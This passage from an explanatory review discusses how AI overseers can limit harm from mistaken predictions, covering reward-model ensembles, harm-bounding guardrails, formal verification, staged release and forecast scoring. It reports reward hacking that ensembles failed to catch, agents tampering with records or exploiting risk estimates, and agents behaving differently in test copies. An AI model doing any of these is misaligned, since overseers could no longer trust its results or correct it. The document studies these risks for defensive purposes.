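Researchers disagree about how serious such errors are in general. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, first show that a tiny error in the assumed model of a person can cause a huge error in the inferred rewards. They consider this unlikely in practice because the example has to be constructed to mislead the learner. Under further assumptions, they prove that

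$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\right]\le\frac{2}{c}\,D$$

where $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the numbers that define the true and inferred rewards, $D$ measures how far the person's real behaviour differs from the assumed model, and $c$ is a constant. The main assumption is roughly that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further never makes that action more likely again.

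The paper also bounds how much false beliefs about the world can contribute to $D$. The bound grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, as in the simulation lemma, so the guarantee is much weaker for long tasks. In the paper's Lunar Lander test with 10 people, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate as the assumed model came closer to how people really played.

Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They object that two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders, so a small value of $\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert$ doesn't guarantee good behaviour. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward function fits the data best, and for not establishing whether their main condition usually holds. Using a measure based on how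 rewards rank policies, Skalse and Abate find that very mild errors in the model of a person can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards. Similarly, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that nearly all standard models lose their guarantees if they are wrong about how actions change the world.

These are worst-case results, and Hong and colleagues' experiments suggest that typical errors are milder. But training an agent on the inferred rewards is a form of selection, and it may favor the cases where those rewards are wrong.

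Ignoring the overseer's mistakes isn't a safe alternative. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared several simulated biases and found that wrongly assuming that a person is roughly rational harmed reward inference much more than the biases themselves did. A learner with a correct model of a person's bias could sometimes learn more from that person than from a rational one.

### Getting the missing information

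The simplest way to learn what an overseer expects is to ask. However, when the overseer thinks the harm is unlikely, a small error in its answer can change the corrected score a lot. In the Python example, the overseer's rating of +6 and its stated 4% chance of breakage gave a corrected score of −10. If the overseer had said 10% while acting on 4%, the developer would have calculated that it valued breakage at only −40. The corrected score would have been +2, and the developer would have approved the upgrade.

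Cases with known outcomes offer a check, since the overseer's ratings of services that have already broken show how much it cares about breakage. The developer can then use the overseer's ratings of *proposed* upgrades to estimate what chance of breakage it must have had in mind, and compare this with the chance it states. Reddy and colleagues apply the same logic by using tasks with known goals. The method works less well if the overseer's values change with the situation, or if its forecasts for old upgrades differ from those for new ones.

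Developers can also try to correct the beliefs before collecting ratings. In Dandekar and colleagues' driving study, participants who had watched videos of the car crashing voiced more safety concerns about its skills than those who had watched it drive well, so the videos seem to have changed beliefs as well as ratings. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an agent's known limitations and regularly showing them examples of its current behaviour. The examples have to be representative, because a developer who left out the failures would be manipulating the raters. The study didn't use participants' stated beliefs to reinterpret their ratings, so it supports informing raters more than correcting their ratings afterwards.

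*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) takes a related approach, treating a user's beliefs and goals as part of a hidden state that the AI has to estimate. This addresses the AI's uncertainty about the user rather than a rater's false predictions.

All these corrections need a better prediction than the overseer's. To correct the rating of the Python upgrade, the developer had to know that the true chance of breakage was 20%. A developer who knows this before the overseer rates the upgrade could tell the overseer instead. Correction is more useful for ratings that already exist, or when the developer wants to apply the overseer's values to many new actions and has a reliable forecaster of their consequences. The developer may have no such forecaster for an unusual research plan, and even perfect knowledge of the overseer's values wouldn't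 show whether the plan will work.

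## How can an overseer limit the harm from predictions it cannot trust?

Even when nobody has a better forecast, an overseer can rate actions lower when their consequences are uncertain, refuse those that might be disastrous on any plausible view, or arrange to observe results while they are still small. It can also try to improve its forecasts. Each remedy helps with some errors, but several fail when everyone involved makes the same mistake.

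### Marking down uncertain actions

Suppose five models predict the value of two plans. They give plan A 8, 9, 7, 8 and 8, and plan B 14, 13, 2, 12 and 14. Plan B has the higher average, 11 against 8, but one model predicts a bad outcome. That prediction may be wrong, or it may be the only one that accounts for a package manager that needs the old Python.

A *pessimistic* score subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

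$$S=\bar v-k\sigma$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average prediction, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the predictions, and $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $k=1$, plan A scores 8 − 0.6 = 7.4 and plan B scores 11 − 4.6 = 6.4, so the overseer chooses A. With any $k$ below about 0.76 it would choose B. Other rules give different scores:

| Rule | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 8 | 11 |
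| Average minus one standard deviation | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| Average minus half the variance (the squared standard deviation) | 7.8 | 0.6 |
| Lowest prediction | 7 | 2 |

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average, the lowest prediction and the variance penalty come from one formula, $-\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-v/\beta}]$. A very large $\beta$ gives the average, and a $\beta$ close to zero gives the lowest prediction. The variance penalty is exact if the predictions follow a bell curve, which plan B's clearly don't. It gives plan B a score of 0.6, below the lowest prediction, while the full formula with the same degree of caution ($\beta=1$) gives 3.6. Five models are also too few to measure disagreement well. Even with a bell curve, the estimated variance is typically off by 71%.

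Researchers used such penalties on world models before they applied them to language models. *MOPO* (2020) describes agents that train inside a learned world model and lose reward wherever the model's predictions might be wrong. If the penalty is large enough to account for the model's errors, the agent can do about as well as any policy that stays where the model is accurate. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies the same idea to real robots.

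*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) provides the most favourable evidence for language models. The researchers trained *ensembles* of five small reward models, identical except for their random seeds, and used them to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. A larger reward model stood in for human judgement. When the researchers reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among raters, the ensembles improved the final score by up to about 75% compared with a single reward model, or 30% with clean labels. With noisy labels, choosing by the ensemble's average prediction still led to over-optimisation, but the variance penalty and the lowest-prediction rule prevented it.

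Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with preferences from real people. On a summarisation task, answers chosen by a single reward model beat the untuned model's answers 85.3% of the time on average, according to a larger reward model. An ensemble of five raised this to 87.3% if its members shared their pretraining (the first stage of training, on general text), and to 90% if they didn't. Subtracting a standard deviation from the ensemble's average score made little difference.

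Reinforcement learning against these ensembles still produced reward hacking. About 50% of a chat assistant's answers were formatted as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data, and summaries doubled in length. All the reward models in each ensemble scored these features highly, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

#### When every model makes the same mistake

If five models all value the Python upgrade at +8 and it is really worth −10, the standard deviation is zero and so is the penalty. More careful analysis of the five scores wouldn't help, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Raising the assumed true value of an action and lowering every model's assumed error by the same amount leaves any set of scores unchanged, so the overseer can't tell from the scores which assumption is right. It needs outside evidence, such as what happened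 after earlier upgrades.

An overseer can instead penalise unfamiliar actions, whether or not the models disagree about them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, so a large error suggests that the reward model may be unreliable there. The method was tested on school maths problems by choosing the best of 512 answers. With the reward model alone, the chosen answer was correct 71.5% of the time, down from a peak of 79.3% with fewer candidates. Adding the penalty raised accuracy to 81.1%.

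On a set of harder reasoning tasks, the reward model alone was right 1.7% of the time, and combining it with the unfamiliarity penalty raised this to 11.0%. Choosing the most typical answer, without the reward model, was right 22.1% of the time. The penalty can therefore protect against a very bad reward model. But it wouldn't catch the Python upgrade, a short, ordinary command whose consequences the overseer has misunderstood.

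#### What caution costs

A strong penalty can also keep an agent from discovering a better option. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with two gambling machines. The agent has data on only one of them, which pays out half the time. Its models disagree roughly ten times as much about the other machine, so with a large enough penalty for disagreement, the agent plays the familiar machine forever, however good the other might be.

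Without the penalty, their agent maximises its average result over all the plausible models. It briefly tries the unknown machine and then keeps playing whichever is better. It loses a little if the unknown machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better. On 33 standard datasets for simulated control tasks, a full version of this method did about as well as the leading cautious methods. A few bad plays on a gambling machine do little harm, but an overseer can't sensibly try a command that might destroy a server just to find out whether it does.

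### Bounding the chance of harm

For actions like that, the average prediction may be too optimistic. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose using the plausible theory that predicts the most harm. They compare this to a committee whose members have different theories of the world, all consistent with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member, so the overseer would use the committee's highest estimate of harm, which is at least as high as the correct member's.

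The theories in the set need not be equally credible. Each starts with a *prior weight*, its plausibility before any evidence. Evidence updates this to a *posterior weight*, which grows if the theory predicted the evidence well. The method ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail then blocks an action if the chance of harm under any remaining theory is above a fixed threshold.

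Here is how this might work for the Python upgrade, with invented figures:

| Theory about the computer | Posterior weight | Chance that the upgrade breaks something |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing depends on the old Python | 70% | 1% |
| A rarely used service depends on it | 25% | 30% |
| The package manager depends on it | 5% | 95% |

The average chance of breakage is 13%. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the package-manager theory doesn't count, because its 5% is less than a tenth of the total. The estimate is then 30%. If $\alpha$ is 0.04, all three theories count and the estimate is 95%.

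Bengio and colleagues prove that this estimate is a genuine upper limit on the true chance of harm, at every step, with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that

$$\alpha<\delta\,P(\tau^*)$$

where $P(\tau^*)$ is the prior weight of the true theory. For 95% confidence ($\delta=0.05$) and a true theory with a prior weight of 10%, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.005. If the true theory's prior weight is one in a million, $\alpha$ has to be below one in 20 million. The guardrail must then take very far-fetched theories seriously, and some of them may predict disaster from almost any action. If the true theory isn't among the candidates at all, the guarantee doesn't apply.

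A small experiment shows the same trade-off. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options, and the game "exploded", killing the agent, if the reward exceeded a certain level. This imitates a conflict between what the user wants and safety. With a low $\alpha$, the guardrail rejected nearly everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With an $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment gives little reason to prefer the bound to an average in practice, even though only the bound has a guarantee.

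It also shows how small the risk of each action has to be. Even with a guardrail that used the true theory, the agent often died when the guardrail allowed a 10% risk per action, because 25 such actions carry a 93% chance of at least one explosion. An overseer that approves 1,000 commands a year and wants a total risk below 5% can accept only about 0.005% per command, which few forecasters could distinguish from a risk ten times larger.

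The guardrail can help prevent tampering. Suppose harm means a broken service under one theory and a service *recorded* as broken under another. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories make the same predictions, so no evidence can separate them. With a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail keeps both. If the theory about real harm counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to falsify the records. MONA addresses a similar problem by removing the agent's incentive to set up such tampering.

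Bengio and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to calculate the posterior weights for realistic theories and how to stop the agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimates. Later work keeps the basic idea. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a system that makes predictions but pursues no goals of its own, as a guardrail for other AIs. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a guardrail that compares the risk of giving an output with the risk of withholding it, and blocks the output if giving it would raise the odds of harm too much. By this measure, a rise from 1% to 2% counts about the same as one from 20% to 33%, since both roughly double the odds. Stopping can also be dangerous, for instance halfway through an upgrade, and the paper notes that a guardrail for agents needs a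 cautious default action.

### Proving safety against an explicit world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes getting stronger assurance by combining a world model, a *safety specification* that defines which outcomes are unacceptable, and a *verifier* that checks whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier could produce a formal proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure.

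*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no automatic guardrail can block every program that behaves in a certain dangerous way while allowing all the others. A finite list of forbidden programs doesn't work either, because infinitely many programs can do the same thing. These results don't rule out a guardrail that blocks every dangerous program along with some harmless ones. Developers can also limit themselves to programs that are easy to check. A commenter on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* argues that engineers can design systems for verification and don't need a method that works on every program.

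The more serious objection is that nobody has an adequate world model. The essay argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules. The commenter replies that physicists understand the fundamental laws of everyday matter. That may be true, but knowing those laws is little help in predicting which service will fail after an upgrade or how customers will react.

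Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the world model need not be complete, as long as it covers the effects that matter for the specification and errs on the side of caution. For example, to prove that a program running in a virtual environment can't alter the system's Python, a verifier needs to model only which files the program can write to, without predicting what the program will do. This guarantee is narrow, though, and doesn't rule out other harms, such as the program sending a customer's data to the wrong person.

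*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* considers the world-model objection and many others, and concludes that none shows the approach to be a poor investment. The world models still have to be built, though, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". Developers could make an imperfect model safer to use by watching for signs that it is wrong and switching the AI to a restricted mode if any appear.

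### Replacing prediction with observation

An overseer needs less foresight if it can undo its mistakes. Suppose an administrator saves a snapshot of the whole system before the Python upgrade, so that a broken system means a loss of 5 instead of 90. With the true 20% chance of breakage, the upgrade is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = +7. Without a snapshot it was worth −10. The upgrade is better than doing nothing as long as the chance of breakage is below 67%, compared with 10% before. An overseer that puts the chance at 4% is still wrong, but the error no longer leads it to approve a harmful upgrade.

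Restoring a snapshot works only if somebody notices the damage while the snapshot is still usable. If a third of breakages appear after the administrator has deleted it, the upgrade's value falls to about +1.3, well below the +6 for a virtual environment. Restoring an old snapshot can also erase a month of new work. It cannot recall an email or make published data private again, so an overseer should put such actions last and check them most carefully.

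*Staged release* limits the damage by applying a change to a few cases first. A company with 1,000 similar computers could upgrade ten of them and wait a week. If 20% of upgrades cause an immediate failure, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten will fail, and on average only two will. Detecting rarer problems takes a much larger first stage. If 1% of upgrades fail, the company has to upgrade about 300 computers for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

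Delayed failures also weaken the test. Suppose that 20% of upgrades still cause a failure, but the failures occur at a steady rate and take 30 days on average to appear. Only about a fifth of them will appear within a week. The chance of seeing any failure among the ten computers then drops to 35%, and the company could easily conclude that the upgrade is safe. Waiting longer helps, but a developer that trains a new agent every few weeks may replace the old one before its mistakes appear.

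A trial on a copy can sometimes shorten the wait. The overseer can move the copy's clock forward and run a month of scheduled jobs in an afternoon. That might reveal a service that fails at the end of the month, but not one that fails because of how real users behave or because another company changes its software. The sandbox tests described earlier produced a large safety gain for only one of three models. An agent that can tell the copy from the original may also behave differently in each.

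The overseer has to decide when to stop predicting and check the real system. Ni and colleagues' work on simulated rollouts suggests letting the world model continue while the situation is familiar and stopping when its uncertainty passes a threshold. With this rule, their rollouts were useful at lengths of 64 to 512 steps, far longer than is usual in such work. An overseer could likewise let an agent carry out many routine steps and require a check of the real system before an unfamiliar one. The rule relies on the world model's own estimate of its uncertainty, so a prediction that is wrong but confident will not trigger a check.

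A research plan can be staged by starting with a small pilot experiment. The pilot can show with few resources that a method doesn't work at all, but an effect that appears in a small model may vanish in a large one. Staging can't help with an action that could do irreversible harm on its first trial, so the overseer has to either rely on prediction or refuse the action.

### Making the forecasts better

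#### Recording and scoring predictions

An overseer that only answers yes or no never finds out how good its forecasts are. It can instead write down a probability each time and calculate its Brier score, the measure used earlier for doctors' forecasts:

$$B=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $p_i$ is a stated probability and $o_i$ is the outcome (1 or 0). A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose an overseer gives each of ten upgrades a 4% chance of breaking something, and two of them do. Its score is (8 × 0.04² + 2 × 0.96²)/10 = 0.186. If it had said 20% each time, its score would have been 0.160.

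The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If the true chance is $q$, the expected score for saying $p$ is $q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$, which is lowest, and so best, when $p=q$. Hahami and colleagues recommend proper scoring rules for reward models too, because ordinary training treats a rater who slightly prefers an answer the same as one who is nearly certain.

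Like accuracy, the Brier score barely penalizes forecasters who ignore rare disasters. For an event with a 1% chance, a forecaster who always says 1% has an expected score of 0.0099, and one who always says 0% has an expected score of 0.0100. Overseers should therefore count the harmful actions they missed separately. To learn what blocked actions would have done, they can run a random sample of them on copies.

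Records also help AI forecasters. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, records raised the average correlation between Claude Opus 5's predicted and actual rankings from 0.51 to 0.77 across five research set-ups. When the model could choose three experiments out of 16, records cut the loss from missing the best one by 58%. In a longer test, where the model chose 24 experiments over several rounds, starting with records increased the best improvement it found by 16%, or by 12% when the records came from other set-ups. These experiments had quick, measurable results, but an overseer has few such records for failures that take months.

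#### Pooling forecasts that are not independent

Afrin and Shihab give a standard formula for how much shared mistakes weaken a pooled forecast. If $J$ forecasters have equally large errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, their average is as accurate as that of

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. This effective number rises very slowly when the correlation is high:

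| Number of forecasters | Effective number, correlation 0.2 | Effective number, correlation 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.3 |

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found the higher correlation among AI models. For individual human forecasters, Spiro cites typical error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events from the forecasting website Metaculus. Their Brier scores were between 0.16 and 0.18, compared with 0.084 for the website's human crowd. All three models tended to overestimate the chance of an event happening.

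A correlation of 0.77 somewhat exaggerates the problem. When something unlikely happens, even excellent forecasters all miss it, so some correlation is unavoidable. The models are also old, and they had only the question and its background, whereas people on the website could follow the news. But newer models may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that the mistakes of more capable models are more alike, even after allowing for their accuracy.

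An overseer may gain little by asking another leading model for a second opinion. A forecast based on different evidence, such as the failure rate of past upgrades or the opinion of the administrator who runs the computer, is likely to add more, even if it is less accurate by itself.

#### Help from AI, and debate about consequences

People who consult an AI may adopt its mistakes. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but also towards the truth. After allowing for that, the models had no clear influence. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as its estimate, so it can't rule out such an effect. These were also practised forecasters, and a tired overseer with a queue of approval requests may defer to the AI more.

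The overseer and the AI can make the same mistake even if neither has influenced the other, because language models learn from what people write. On questions that closed before ChatGPT appeared, the models' average errors by topic correlated with the crowd's (0.87). That comparison covers only five topics, and the resemblance disappeared on later questions.

*Debate* is meant to expose such mistakes. Two AI systems argue for opposite predictions, and the overseer decides which is more convincing. In the Python example, one might claim that the upgrade is routine, and the other might reply that the package manager uses the old version. The overseer can check that reply by running a command, even if it would not have foreseen the problem itself. Debate should work best when the disagreement comes down to a fact the overseer can check now, which is rarely the case when the question is whether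 a research plan will succeed. Also, if both systems wrongly believe that nothing depends on the old Python, neither will raise the problem.

A convincing explanation can make forecasts more consistent without making them more accurate. In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models forecast the results of machine-learning experiments, with and without an AI's explanation of why the planned change should work. In 72 experiments on predicting whether chemicals are toxic, the explanations reduced the typical difference between one model's repeated forecasts by 64.5%, but the average error barely changed, from 0.0206 to 0.0204. With a second, related model, repeated forecasts also agreed more closely, but the error rose from 0.0182 to 0.0202.

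In a separate test, the researchers gave the models an explanation of a mechanism that they knew to be correct, and the forecasts became more accurate. So the models could use a good explanation, but the AI-written ones weren't reliably good enough to help. Ning and colleagues didn't test debate, where an opponent could attack a bad explanation, but their results suggest that a debate can make an overseer more consistent without making it more accurate. The overseer should therefore score the forecasts it makes after debates, just as it scores its other forecasts.

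### Choosing among the remedies

The remedies mostly address different errors, so an overseer can combine them. For the Python upgrade, a snapshot and a trial on one computer would probably limit harm more than a panel of AI forecasters would. For an action that can't be undone, the overseer has to depend more on cautious scoring and harm bounds, which have weaker evidence behind them.

| Remedy | Error it addresses | Main cost | Strength of evidence |
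|---|---|---|---|
| Penalising disagreement | Mistakes that differ between models | Several models to run; may reject good new options | Moderate: large gains in simulation, smaller ones with human preferences |
| Penalising unfamiliar actions | Unreliable scores for unusual actions, even if all models share the error | May reject useful new ideas | Limited: good results on reasoning problems with one small language model |
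| Bounding harm over plausible theories | Averages that hide a plausible disaster | Blocks many harmless actions; hard to compute | Proof under strong assumptions; mixed results in a toy experiment |
| Proof against a world model | Violations of a precise safety rule | Building the model and the specification | Strong for narrow software properties; undemonstrated for open-ended tasks |
| Reversible steps and staged release | Any mistake whose damage appears early and is limited or repairable | Delay, backups and monitoring | Sound in principle, but weak for delayed harm |
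| Trials on copies | Wrong predictions of immediate effects | An accurate copy and extra computing | Mixed results in sandbox tests |
| Recording and scoring forecasts | Overconfidence and ignored base rates | Record-keeping; slow for rare or delayed events | Good for AI forecasts of experiments; little direct evidence for overseers |
| Pooling forecasts | Mistakes that differ between forecasters | More forecasters; little gain if they think alike | Good for varied groups of people, weaker for similar AI models |
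| AI explanations and debate | Facts the overseer has overlooked | Time; persuasive but wrong arguments | Weak: AI explanations gave no confirmed gain in accuracy |
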